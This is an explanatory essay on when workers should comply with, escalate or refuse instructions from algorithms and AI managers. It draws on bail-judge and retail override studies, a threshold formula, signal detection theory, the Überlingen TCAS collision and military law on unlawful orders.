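Bail judges in a large American city did much worse. In the United States, a bail judge decides whether a defendant goes home or to jail before trial. The law in this city directs judges to release most people while limiting misconduct, which means missing a court date or being arrested again. The judges received a report with two risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 cases before 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges overrode 18% of the recommendations: about 12% of those to release and more than half of those to detain.

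A judge who releases more people will usually see more misconduct, however good their judgement. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate:

*effect of the judge's discretion = misconduct rate among those the judge released − misconduct rate if the algorithm had released the same share*

Suppose a judge releases 80% of defendants, and 18% of those released miss court or are arrested again. If releasing the 80% with the lowest risk scores would have led to a rate of 15%, the judge's choices added three percentage points. A negative result would mean the judge chose better than the algorithm. A judge who ranks defendants in the same order as the algorithm scores zero, even if the judge is stricter or more lenient.

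Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. To get around this, the researchers relied on the court's near-random assignment of cases among the judges on duty, which means lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. They tracked how misconduct changes as judges release more of the people in a given range of scores, and used this to estimate the misconduct rate if judges had released all of them.

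On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had chosen at random. The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates or only new arrests, and when they looked separately at defendants of different races and ages. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, cautions that 62 judges are a small sample.

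Merchants at a car-parts retailer also made results worse on average when they overrode a data-driven tool. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) found that the merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% on average. Overrides increased profitability for products whose sales were still growing but reduced it for mature and declining ones. A part for a new car model has a short sales record, so a merchant who talks to garages may have information that the tool lacks. When a part has been sold for ten years, its sales record probably already reflects most of what the merchant could add.

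Data from another large retailer fit this explanation. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* reports that managers improved forecasts by overriding the model when it had little historical data or conditions were uncertain, but made forecasts worse when others pressured them or their incentives conflicted with accuracy.

### Knowing something the system does not

Economists call facts that a person has and the algorithm lacks "private information", even if they aren't secret. The results above suggest that an override helps when it rests on such a fact and tends to hurt when it comes from habit, pressure or a general distrust of the system. Allegheny's screeners had correct records where the tool had zeros, and the teams in the trial knew what had changed in a family. In a randomised trial involving student advisers at Georgia State University, which *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty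 Sway Human Experts?* also cites, researchers estimated that advisers had plausibly used context the algorithm lacked to target about two-thirds of their interventions.

But having private information is not enough. The bail judges had plenty, because their reports contained details that the algorithm ignored, such as a full description of the charges and sometimes a note that the defendant seemed mentally ill. To test whether such details helped each judge, Angelova and colleagues built a second algorithm that predicted the judges' decisions using only the facts available to the first. If a judge does better than this second algorithm, something outside those facts must be helping. The successful judges did better than it and the others did worse, so for most judges the extra details made decisions less accurate.

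The less successful judges gave too much weight to weak predictors, such as an out-of-state address, and too little to some strong ones. They also overreacted to striking events: after hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they jailed more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases, with no detectable benefit. In a survey, they ranked demographic factors such as race as far more important than the successful judges did. The successful judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and what a defendant could afford to pay.

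Even a relevant fact helps only if it changes the decision by the right amount. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, asked online participants to predict demand for 20 products with an algorithm's predictions in front of them. Participants tended to average the two figures in a fixed proportion:

*final forecast = w × own forecast + (1 − w) × algorithm's forecast*

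They kept the weight *w* about the same whether or not they knew something the algorithm did not. A café manager who always averages her own forecast with the system's, for example, has a *w* of one half. The system forecasts 100 sandwiches for Saturday, but she knows a street festival will double demand. She forecasts 200, orders 150 and runs out. The next week there is no festival, and the system again forecasts 100. She has a hunch it will be 140, orders 120 and throws 20 away. She relied on the system too much in the first week and too little in the second.

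This habit increased the participants' prediction errors by 20–61%. In a second experiment, the researchers told participants which facts the algorithm used, and errors fell by 25%. In a third, they encouraged participants to stop averaging and to depart from the algorithm only to account for their private information, and errors fell by 34%. The participants were not employees, but both interventions take little effort, so a trainer could try them with a real system.

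*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* gives a mathematical argument for a similar approach, in which the expert is asked how much the algorithm should adjust its figure for information that only the expert has. Employers often ask for a complete forecast instead and feed that to the algorithm. In the paper's models, asking for the adjustment leads to more accurate predictions when human judgement contains random error. An expert who forecasts from scratch can introduce errors into what the algorithm already has right, and estimating only the effect of the festival avoids this.

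People also find it hard to tell which of their facts are private, meaning unknown to the AI. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes a study by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz of radiologists using the AI assistance of that time. The radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight compared with their own, and did not allow for the overlap between the two. If a radiologist and a program both respond to the same shadow on a scan, their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent findings would be. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) presents a more general model, in which the value of an AI's help depends on what it adds to what the person already knows and on how well the person combines the two. The same reasoning applies to disagreement. An employee who objects to an instruction because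 of a document the system has already read has a different opinion about the document, which may be right, but no private information.

The private-information account also suggests why the social workers did so much better than the judges. The tool in the child-protection trial predicted whether a child would end up in foster care, while the teams also had to consider whether an investigation would do any good. The teams had several people in the room and their own sources of information. The judges had less to add to the algorithm because their narrow legal aim closely matched what it predicted. They also had little time, and generally decided from the report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes.

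Some good objections need no private information, because anyone can check the evidence that the system is plainly wrong. The Greek teachers could have corrected the mark by counting the right answers on the screen, and the students in Skitka's simulator could have looked at a gauge.

Most of the algorithms in these field studies were scoring or optimisation tools from 2022 or earlier. Current AI agents can read case notes, emails and photographs that those tools did not use, so employees now have fewer facts that the system lacks. The remaining ones are often local or very recent, such as a wet floor, a caller's tone of voice or a kitchen without a stove.

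### Differences between people, and who needs which training

No single policy on overrides would suit all 62 judges. An employer who saw only the average 2.4-point rise in misconduct might forbid overrides, and would lose the judgement of about six judges who were better than the algorithm. If the employer had instead watched one of those six at work, they might let all 62 override, and about 56 would make worse decisions than the algorithm.

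Without data on outcomes, it is hard to tell who overrides an algorithm well. The successful judges were similar to the rest in experience, demographics and political affiliation. They overrode the algorithm about as often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The one notable difference was that far fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. Seniority, confidence and a low override rate are therefore poor reasons to trust one person's overrides over another's.

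People who seldom object, like the teachers, need practice in checking. Megalokonomou, who is developing a course for teachers on overseeing AI, argues in *AI blind spot* that people need to see how and when their own judgement is likely to fail, not just be told that AI can be wrong. More encouragement to speak up would make matters worse for people who object often but no better than chance. They need to learn which facts the system already uses, which other facts predict the outcome, and which vivid ones do not. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges to focus on the most relevant facts that the algorithm leaves out, such as a defendant's finances when setting bail, but they have not tested whether such lessons work.

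Employees whose overrides are usually right need little of this, and an employer can use their reasons to teach the others. Until the others improve, it may be sensible to require a supervisor's approval for some of their overrides. This requirement need not stop them from overriding the algorithm. Allegheny's screeners needed approval to close a case marked as mandatory, and they still closed about a third of those cases.

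The Allegheny screeners had learned to interpret the records without a score, which may have helped them recognise when a score was wrong. New employees who have never done the job without the system may have to learn that skill deliberately, for example by deciding old cases before seeing the system's recommendations.

Sorting employees into these groups takes more data than most employers have. Angelova and colleagues left out judges with fewer than 100 cases, and the rest had about 600 each. A shop assistant who overrides an AI manager five times a year will never build up that many cases, so an employer would have to test them with instructions it already knows are right or wrong.

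## Deciding when to comply, ask or refuse

A person who receives a doubtful instruction has to judge how doubtful it must be to justify objecting. That depends on how likely the instruction is to be wrong and how bad each possible mistake would be. A trainer with rough estimates of these can calculate a threshold and teach it as a rule.

### The threshold

Let *p* be the chance that the instruction is wrong, *H* the harm of obeying a wrong instruction and *D* the cost of refusing a right one. Suppose for now that the person can only comply or refuse, and that obeying a right instruction or refusing a wrong one costs nothing. Then:

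*expected cost of complying = p × H*

*expected cost of refusing = (1 − p) × D*

Refusing is cheaper when the first figure is larger than the second, which rearranges to:

*refuse if p > D / (D + H)*

Suppose a hospital's AI system instructs a nurse to give a dose. Giving a wrong dose would do 100 units of harm, and withholding a right one would do 20. The nurse should refuse if the chance that the dose is wrong is more than 20/120, or one in six. She may therefore be right to refuse an instruction that she thinks is probably correct. If the two mistakes were equally harmful, the threshold would be one half. Hospitals rarely know the harms exactly, but the threshold depends only on their ratio, which is easier to estimate.

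Most workplaces also let people escalate. Let *E* be the loss from passing the instruction to someone who settles it correctly, including the delay and both people's time. This loss is the same whether or not the instruction is wrong, so escalating beats complying when *p* is above *E/H* and beats refusing when *p* is below 1 − *E/D*. If the loss from calling the pharmacist is 2 units, the nurse should escalate when *p* is between 0.02 and 0.90, comply when it is lower, and refuse when it is higher.

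As *E* increases, this range narrows from both ends, and it vanishes once *E* exceeds *HD/(H + D)*, which is about 16.7 here. That limit is always lower than both *H* and *D*, so escalating is never worthwhile when *E* is larger than the loss from the mistake. At Andon Market, for example, it would not be worth taking half an hour of a founder's time to avoid one surplus box of candles.

These formulas count the losses of everyone affected, but an employee's own losses may be quite different. If refusing a correct instruction means a loss of 20 for the hospital but could get the nurse fired, she may act as though *D* were 200, which raises her threshold from 0.17 to 0.67. A course that teaches the hospital's threshold will not change her decisions much while she faces that penalty.

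The formulas also allow enough convenience to outweigh any harm. Most people and legal systems reject this for some acts, such as killing a prisoner. For those acts, a trainer should teach a prohibition instead of a threshold.

### A thousand instructions

Small differences in how readily people object add up over many instructions. Suppose again that the system issues 1,000 instructions, 20 of them wrong, but now with the same costs as in the nurse's case. A worker with a catch rate of 70% and a false objection rate of 5% objects 63 times and is right 14 times. After a course raises her catch rate to 80% and her false objection rate to 15%, she objects 163 times and is right 16 times.

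| | Catch rate | False objection rate | Objections (justified) | Total cost if she refuses | Total cost if she escalates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always obeying | 0% | 0% | 0 (0) | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Before the course | 70% | 5% | 63 (14) | 1,580 | 726 |
| After the course | 80% | 15% | 163 (16) | 3,340 | 726 |
| After a better course | 80% | 5% | 65 (16) | 1,380 | 530 |

If every objection is a refusal, the course more than doubles the total cost. Before it, she misses six errors at 100 each and wrongly refuses 49 instructions at 20 each, for a total of 1,580. Afterwards she misses four errors but wrongly refuses 147 instructions, for a total of 3,340, which is well above the cost of obeying everything. This is because refusal is justified only when at least 17% of the refused instructions are wrong, and the course lowers that share from 22% to 10%.

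If every objection is an escalation, the course doesn't change the total cost. The 100 extra escalations cost 2 units each, which cancels out the 200 units saved by the two extra catches. If an escalation cost 1 unit, the course would cut the total from 663 to 563, but at 5 units it would raise the total from 915 to 1,215. An employer should therefore find out what an escalation costs before deciding whether to encourage more of them.

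The system's error rate matters just as much. Suppose an update cuts the number of wrong instructions from 20 to five, while the worker's original rates of 70% and 5% stay the same. Obeying every instruction would now cost 500. Refusing the ones she thinks are wrong would cost 1,145, because nearly all her refusals would be of right instructions, and escalating them instead would cost about 257. Because an update can turn refusals that used to save money into a loss, employers need to review their thresholds after major updates.

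### Better judgement or more suspicion

The first course in the table raised the catch rate, but a higher catch rate alone doesn't show that the training succeeded. The course could have changed how well the worker tells wrong instructions from right ones, how much evidence she needs before she objects, or both. Signal detection theory, a statistical method for studying how people tell a signal from background noise, measures these two changes separately.

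The theory assumes that every instruction gives her some impression of wrongness. Wrong instructions tend to give a stronger impression than right ones, but the two groups overlap, and each follows a bell curve of the same width. She objects whenever the impression passes a cut-off. The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is her sensitivity, written *d′* ("d prime"). The position of the cut-off is her criterion, *c*:

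*d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false objection rate)*

*c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false objection rate)]*

Here *z* converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, and most spreadsheets can calculate it. A lower *c* means she objects on weaker evidence.

Before the course, the worker's *d′* was about 2.17 and her *c* was 0.56. Afterwards they were 1.88 and 0.10, so she had become much more suspicious and, if anything, slightly worse at telling wrong instructions from right ones. Had she become more suspicious with no change in *d′*, she would have reached the 80% catch rate with a false objection rate of about 9%, not 15%. With only 20 wrong instructions, however, chance could easily produce a fall in *d′* of this size. The better course in the table raises *d′* to about 2.49 and reduces costs whether she refuses or escalates.

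More suspicion can be useful, because the best criterion depends on what happens after an objection. If the worker keeps her original *d′* of 2.17 and can only refuse, she minimises the total loss by catching 51% of errors and objecting to fewer than 2% of right instructions. If she can escalate, she does best by catching 86% of errors and objecting to 14% of right instructions. Trainers should therefore decide whether people can escalate or only refuse before teaching them how suspicious to be.

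*Beyond AI advice* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a signal detection model of people who take advice from an AI system. If the person and the AI are about equally accurate, results are best when the person leans towards neither accepting nor rejecting advice. A general tendency to accept the AI's advice improves results if the AI is more accurate, but can worsen them if the person is.

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection to people who oversee AI, covering both unfair and inaccurate outputs. An experiment in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) shows why it helps to measure the criterion separately. In it, 290 people solved word puzzles by judging whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some had no help, some saw recommendations from GPT-4 that were right 70% of the time, and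 some could explore the evidence with AI help but saw no recommendation.

Accuracy and *d′* did not differ significantly between the groups. But people who saw recommendations accepted a theme on weaker evidence than people without help, which changed the kinds of errors they made. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation needed about as much evidence to accept a theme (their criterion) as people without help, but they took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for people who saw a plain recommendation. Participants who knew more about the task had a higher *d′* but did not differ in their criterion.

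The puzzles are quite different from real instructions, and each person did only 20 of them, but the experiment suggests that software can change how much evidence people require without a noticeable change in overall accuracy. It is also a reason to include experienced staff in any test, since their knowledge may not protect them from this shift.

### Measures of appropriate reliance

Researchers who study AI advice use "appropriate reliance" to mean following the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. They do not agree on how to measure it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found three approaches.

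Ten of the experiments counted over-reliance, or accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance, or rejecting right advice. These are close to the measures a trainer already has: if people accept 30% of wrong instructions, their catch rate is 70%, and under-reliance corresponds to the false objection rate. Another ten looked at whether people changed their minds. Participants answered first, saw the AI's advice and then gave a final answer, which allowed the researchers to calculate two rates:

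*relative AI reliance = share of cases in which the person switched to the AI's answer, when the person was wrong at first and the AI was right*

*relative self-reliance = share of cases in which the person kept their own answer, when the person was right at first and the AI was wrong*

Suppose a nurse reviews 100 old cases in this way. In 20, she is wrong at first and the AI is right, and she switches in 15, so her relative AI reliance is 75%. In 10, she is right at first and the AI is wrong, but she keeps her answer in only 4, so her relative self-reliance is 40%. She gives way too easily, which a plain count of wrong answers could hide because it would also include cases where she and the AI independently made the same mistake and the advice changed nothing.

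The remaining two experiments used "dominance", a measure of whether the AI's influence on the final decision was helpful or harmful. It covers all eight combinations of a right or wrong first answer, right or wrong advice and a right or wrong final answer.

How often people agree with the AI, or change their answers after seeing its advice, is as poor a measure of appropriate reliance as how often they override it. Both rates would rise if a team began to obey every wrong instruction. Trust questionnaires have a similar weakness, since people can trust a system highly and still follow it at the wrong moments.

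Even the better measures fit instructions imperfectly. The two relative rates can only be calculated if people answer before seeing the AI's answer, but a packer whose scanner shows the next shelf hasn't formed an opinion about where to go. Asking for one in a test changes the job under study. All three approaches score a final decision as right or wrong, with no separate score for escalating. A nurse who sends a doubtful dose to the pharmacist has done well even if she never works out the correct dose. The rates also don't account for stakes, so accepting a fatal dose counts the same as accepting a badly worded label.

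The experiments were also very different from most workplaces. Twenty of the 22 used novices, and seven used a simulated AI. Most involved advice with one correct answer, but an instruction from a language model can be partly right. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives this as one reason why older measures do not transfer well to such models. For example, Luna's rota might be sensible for six days and unlawful on the seventh, so a trainer would have to score the employee's response to each part separately.

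### When nobody can estimate the chance of error

Few people can say whether an instruction has a 10% or a 20% chance of being wrong. Skitka's students, for example, guessed an error rate of about 18% for an aid that was wrong 6% of the time. With *H* at 100, *D* at 20 and nobody to call, their guess would justify refusing every instruction, while the true rate would justify obeying all of them. If someone is available and escalating carries a loss of 2, escalating is the best choice at either rate. An accurate estimate of *p* therefore matters less when the loss from escalating is small.

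An employer can also do much of the estimating in advance from records of past errors. Suppose 20 of 1,000 past instructions were wrong. A warning sign, such as a dose outside the usual range, appeared in 12 of those 20 and in 30 of the 980 correct ones. Of the 42 instructions with the sign, 12 were wrong, or 29%. Of the 958 without it, eight were wrong, or 0.8%. Given the consequences of each choice in the nurse's example, the rule is to escalate an instruction that has the sign and comply with one that does not. The nurse has to look for the sign but doesn't have to estimate probabilities. Quick checks like this are often the best first step, because looking at the chart takes much less effort than making a call.

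Sometimes an instruction is so unusual that no record helps. A person can then compare the worst outcome of each response and choose the least bad. For the nurse these are 100 for complying, 20 for refusing and 2 for escalating, so she should escalate. Using this rule for all 1,000 instructions would lead to a total loss of 2,000, the same as obeying them all, so it suits only rare cases, such as the first time an AI manager tells a shop assistant to dismiss a colleague.

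The AI system might also report its own confidence. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) uses a signal detection model to show that a less accurate AI can lead to better decisions than a more accurate one if its confidence better indicates when it is right. A system that is wrong 5% of the time but flags most of its errors may be safer to work under than one that is wrong 3% of the time and equally confident throughout. But Ibrahim and colleagues warn that language models often state errors as fluently and confidently as facts. An employer should compare a system's stated confidence with its results before telling staff to rely on it.

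### When the person who decides is also wrong

So far, the person who receives an escalation has always been right. In practice, a tired supervisor may approve a wrong instruction or cancel a right one. Let *r* be the chance of wrongly approving and *s* the chance of wrongly cancelling. If the employee accepts the supervisor's decision, then:

*expected cost of escalating = E + p × r × H + (1 − p) × s × D*

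If the supervisor approves 20% of the wrong instructions and cancels 5% of the right ones, the nurse should escalate when *p* is between about 0.04 and 0.44, instead of between 0.02 and 0.90. Above 0.44, she should refuse rather than let this supervisor decide, though she can still report the problem while withholding the dose.

The supervisor's approval makes an error less likely but doesn't rule it out. If the nurse was 70% sure that a dose was wrong before this supervisor approved it, she should now put the chance at about 33%. That is still above the 17% threshold for refusing, so she should ask what the supervisor checked, or go to someone else.

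Training is also worth less when supervisors make mistakes. With this supervisor, the total cost for the worker in the table would rise from 1,055 before the first course to 1,193 after it, so the course would no longer break even. The real loss would probably be larger, because a supervisor who receives 163 objections instead of 63 has less time for each one.

Escalation helps least when the supervisor makes the same errors as the system. If he only looks at the screen that gave the wrong dose, he will approve almost every mistake, and *r* approaches 1. Escalating to him then takes time and catches almost no mistakes, so it is little better than asking the system to confirm its own instruction.

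### Commands to obey at once

Some instructions leave no time to escalate, and people are trained to obey a few of these immediately. The best-known example is the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which warns airline pilots about nearby aircraft. It first issues a traffic advisory, the spoken words "traffic, traffic". If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, a command such as "climb" or "descend". When two equipped aircraft are on a collision course, their systems coordinate so that one crew climbs and the other descends.

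On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev carrying 69 people and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. According to the German accident bureau's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (BFU, 2004), both crews heard "traffic, traffic" at 21:34:42 UTC. Seven seconds later a controller in Zurich told the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly. As he finished speaking, TCAS commanded the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend.

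The Boeing's pilots obeyed TCAS. In the Tupolev, the co-pilot pointed out that TCAS said "climb", and the captain replied, "He is guiding us down." The controller repeated his instruction and gave the wrong position for the other aircraft. TCAS then commanded the Tupolev to increase its climb, and the co-pilot spoke up again, but the crew kept descending. The aircraft collided 36 seconds after the first command, killing all 71 people.

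The controller was working alone while a colleague rested. He was covering two workstations with a faulty telephone system and without the usual visual warning of conflicts. The BFU concluded that his instruction came too late to keep the required distance, but would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not also issued commands. The Tupolev's captain followed the controller's instruction, which proved fatal because the Boeing's crew was following a TCAS command coordinated with the one given to the Tupolev.

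The threshold formula shows why obeying TCAS is the better rule. If ignoring a correct command causes 10,000 units of harm and obeying a false one causes 10, a pilot should refuse only when more than 99.9% sure that the command is false. Pilots can almost never be that sure. At night and at high altitude they can barely judge another aircraft's distance or height, and the BFU stressed that they have no better basis for a decision than TCAS. Asking the controller doesn't help either, because it takes time needed for the manoeuvre. The Boeing's crew reported its descent, but the controller was dealing with a third aircraft and did not hear.

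The rules in 2002 were less clear. Some international guidance let pilots use their own judgement, and parts of the Tupolev's manual gave air traffic control priority. According to SKYbrary, an aviation safety website, the International Civil Aviation Organization changed its provisions after Überlingen and an earlier near miss over Yaizu, Japan, between two aircraft carrying 677 people. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* now requires pilots to follow the command immediately, even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction, and they must tell the controller as soon as their workload allows.

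Pilots must obey the collision-avoidance system only once it issues a command. After a traffic advisory, according to EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Bulletin 19*, they must keep following the controller and ask if in doubt. At Überlingen, the command came 14 seconds after the advisory. Pilots therefore have to learn opposite responses to the two messages and switch between them within seconds.

Many pilots do not follow TCAS commands promptly. *What's Going On Up There?* (Drozdowski and Michalski, 2020) analysed radar data from more than nine million flight hours over Europe. Of the commands that lasted longer than eight seconds, pilots had followed 38% within that time and were flying in the opposite direction in 34% of cases. Of those that lasted longer than 12 seconds, pilots had followed 55%. Radar data can be a few seconds late and imprecise about vertical speed, and about two-thirds of all the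 commands only told pilots to level off. The study could not establish how much danger resulted. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA Not Followed* summarises a survey of 3,800 pilots in which 15% of commands were not followed, most often because the pilots had seen the other aircraft. These pilots probably believed they had information that TCAS lacked.

Obeying at once has drawbacks when the command is false. On 1 March 2025, crews approaching Reagan National Airport in Washington received collision warnings when no other aircraft was near. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the warnings affected at least a dozen flights and that some crews broke off their landings. Senator Ted Cruz blamed anti-drone tests by the Secret Service and the Navy, according to Fortune (2025), though FLYING's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts* reports the agency's denial. An abandoned landing uses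 fuel and time and carries some risk, but it is far less harmful than a collision. Frequent false warnings would be a bigger problem, because pilots would start to doubt the real ones.

Few instructions from AI systems warrant immediate obedience. It makes sense only when delay is dangerous, a needless response does little harm and the system has proved more reliable than the person's own view of the situation. It matters even more when other people are already acting on the same plan. In a warehouse, "stop the conveyor" and "leave this aisle" could qualify, but "restart the conveyor" should not, because a mistake could crush someone's hand and waiting only delays the work.

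Trainers should keep the list of such commands short and rehearse them separately from ordinary instructions. The Tupolev's pilots had learned about TCAS in a classroom but never practised with it in a simulator. The Boeing's pilots had practised, but never with a controller telling them to do the opposite. EUROCONTROL recommends realistic simulator sessions in which pilots don't know a command is coming. A warehouse could run a similar unannounced drill in which a supervisor calls out "carry on" just after the system tells everyone to leave the aisle.

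## What the law on unlawful orders teaches about refusal

Like pilots, soldiers learn to carry out some commands at once. They also learn that they must refuse an order to commit an obvious crime, and courts have spent decades deciding which orders qualify. Trainers can borrow much from this law, but it deals mainly with criminal orders from human commanders, and many bad instructions from AI systems are simply mistaken.

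### The presumption and its exceptions

An American soldier starts by presuming that an order is lawful. According to The Orders Project's *A Sourcebook for Advising Military Personnel* (2025), a handbook from a non-partisan legal group, a lawful order must come from someone with the authority to give it, serve a military purpose, respect the recipient's legal rights and name a specific thing to do or not do. A soldier who disobeys such an order does so "at the subordinate's peril". The maximum penalty for wilfully disobeying a superior officer is five years in prison, or death in time of war. One court held that an order was still an order even though it contained the word "please".

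The presumption that orders are lawful lets soldiers act without checking the legality of each one. Under the US Defense Department's Law of War Manual, they do not have to screen orders for "questionable points of legality".

A soldier who actually knows that an order is unlawful loses this protection. Suppose a captain orders a gunner to shell a farmhouse. Most gunners could obey in good faith, but one who has just seen medics turn the farmhouse into a field hospital would have to refuse.

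A soldier must also refuse a manifestly unlawful order, meaning one whose illegality would be plain to a person of ordinary sense and understanding, whether or not the soldier noticed it. The manual's examples are firing on shipwrecked people and killing defenceless people who have surrendered.

The leading American case arose from the massacre at My Lai in Vietnam, where US soldiers killed hundreds of unarmed villagers on 16 March 1968. A court-martial convicted Lieutenant William Calley of murdering 22 of them. Calley said his commander had ordered him to kill everyone in the village. The trial judge told the panel to decide what orders Calley had received, and then whether he had known they were unlawful. They could consider his rank, age, education, training and combat experience as evidence of what he knew. If he had not known, they had to ask whether an ordinary person would have. In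 1973 the appeal court upheld the conviction, holding that anyone, whatever their intelligence, should have realised such an order was illegal.

International law has a similar rule, which Grimal and Pollard, in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, quote in full. Under Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, a person who commits a crime on the orders of a government or a superior is still responsible unless three conditions all hold:

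- the person had a legal obligation to obey;
- the person did not know that the order was unlawful;
- the order was not manifestly unlawful.

The article adds that orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity are always manifestly unlawful.

### The United States, Germany and Australia

Countries differ in how much they ask a soldier to judge. American soldiers need only distinguish lawful orders from unlawful ones, which Grimal and Pollard call a narrow duty. Before 1945, German soldiers swore unconditional obedience to Hitler. West Germany later built its army around the "citizen in uniform", a soldier who keeps a citizen's rights and conscience. German soldiers now have more to consider than American soldiers do. They must not obey an order to commit a crime. They also need not obey an order that violates human dignity, including their own, serves no military purpose, or could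 not reasonably be expected of them.

American and German courts responded very differently to two officers who objected to the Iraq War. In 2006 Lieutenant Ehren Watada of the US Army refused to deploy because he believed the war was illegal. American courts treat the decision to send troops abroad as a political question, so the court did not let him argue that the war was illegal, and he eventually left the army with the worst administrative discharge an officer can receive. A German major refused to work on a NATO computing project because it might support the same war. In 2005 a German court acquitted him on grounds of freedom of conscience and held that he should get other work. The court described a soldier's duty as a "thinking" obedience that takes account of an order's consequences.

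Australian law is closer to the American approach but gives more guidance on unclear orders. Under the Defence Force Discipline Act 1982, a soldier has a defence for obeying an unlawful order if they did not know, and could not reasonably be expected to know, that it was unlawful. Walker-Munro explains in *Autonomous systems, superior orders and manifest unlawfulness* that soldiers may presume an order lawful only if it falls within the superior's professional competence, which excludes, for example, an officer's order to walk his wife's poodle. If an order is ambiguous, the soldier must ask for clarification and, if they cannot get it, act within the law of armed conflict.

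The Australian rule about ambiguity is the easiest of these to use in a workplace, because it settles in advance what a person should do when nobody answers. For example, a hospital could tell its porters to follow the normal safety rules for moving patients if an instruction is unclear and they cannot reach a supervisor.

### Grey cases

A military judge decides whether an order was lawful, but only after the soldier has obeyed or refused it. The soldier's position under American law then depends on what the judge finds:

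| The order turns out to be | If the soldier obeyed | If the soldier refused |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful | No offence | Up to five years in prison, or death in wartime |
| Unlawful, but not obviously | A defence, unless the soldier knew | No offence, though the soldier's career may suffer |
| Obviously unlawful | No defence | No offence |

A soldier who misjudges a grey case can therefore be punished for obeying, if a judge later thinks the order was obviously illegal, or for refusing, if the order turns out to have been lawful. The risks are unequal because a reasonable mistake can excuse obeying an unlawful order, but a sincere belief that an order was illegal does not excuse refusing a lawful one. In a 2001 case that the Orders Project's handbook describes, a soldier who refused to wear a United Nations beret had no defence even though he believed the order was illegal. The law thus pushes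 doubtful soldiers towards obedience, much as the threat of dismissal would push the nurse in the earlier example towards giving a dose she doubts.

A recent American dispute shows how much of the law on unlawful orders is unclear. In November 2025 six members of Congress released a video urging troops to refuse illegal orders, and one of them, Senator Mark Kelly, said, "Our laws are clear." President Trump accused the six of sedition. In *Congress Must Define 'Unlawful Order' Under Military Law*, Maurer (2026), a former army lawyer, replies that the law is clear only at the extremes and that American military law doesn't define an unlawful order exactly. His example is the US strikes on boats suspected of smuggling drugs. An order to kill shipwrecked survivors would be plainly illegal, but whether the first missile was lawful depends on the president's constitutional powers, murder statutes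 and treaties, which a drone operator is in no position to assess.

Even specialists disagree about whether those strikes are lawful. Campbell (2026), in *UN report says drug boat strikes are war crimes*, reports that they had killed 223 people by September 2026. A United Nations expert found reasonable grounds to believe that the killings were murders under international law, while the US government maintains that they are lawful acts in an armed conflict. The troops involved may also know very little. A special operations veteran told Campbell that a helicopter's door gunner may know only that the targets are some kind of drug traffickers. A warehouse worker who gets instructions through a long chain of software also has little information to judge them by, though less is at stake.

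Maurer wants Congress to define an unlawful order. His draft definition includes orders to commit a crime, orders that conflict with the Constitution and orders beyond the authority of the person giving them. But Eugene Fidell, an editor of the Orders Project's handbook, wrote in 2020 that the law was probably as clear as it could be. Maurer's definition would give soldiers a useful list, but it would not have settled the argument about the boats, because the two sides disagree about whether the strikes are crimes.

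Employers have an easier task than Congress because they can settle many grey cases before they arise. A shop could decide that no one works a seventh consecutive day without written approval from a named manager. Its staff could then recognise a bad rota without knowing California labour law.

Employers should also avoid teaching contradictory rules about refusal. US Army doctrine, as Maurer quotes it, directs soldiers to disobey "an unlawful or immoral order". But under the Manual for Courts-Martial, the official guide to military trials, conscience does not excuse disobeying a lawful order. A soldier who follows the doctrine and disobeys a lawful order because it seems immoral could therefore go to prison.

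### What service members learn to do

The Orders Project's *Responding to Potentially Unlawful Orders* (2025), a one-page guide for service members, turns the law into a procedure:

1. Get the order clearly, preferably in writing, and make sure who it comes from.
2. Restate it to the person who gave it.
3. Disobey if it requires a clearly criminal act, or if you know that it breaks the law.
4. If it is unclear, seek advice at once from the chain of command, a military lawyer, an inspector general or a chaplain. Do not announce a refusal.
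5. Write down who gave the order, when, where and in front of whom.
6. If you have to comply, do only what the order requires and keep your notes.

Restating an order takes a few seconds and can expose a misunderstanding before anyone acts on it. Hearing the order in someone else's words may also be enough to make the superior change it. Restating an instruction to an AI manager can also clear up an ambiguity, but if a factual error remains, the employee should escalate.

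The handbook also raises the possibility of interpreting a doubtful order in a lawful way. A leader told to have protesters shot in the legs might instead tell the troops to show firmness within the limits of the law. This may prevent the harm, but as with quiet disobedience at work, the superior may never learn that the order was unacceptable.

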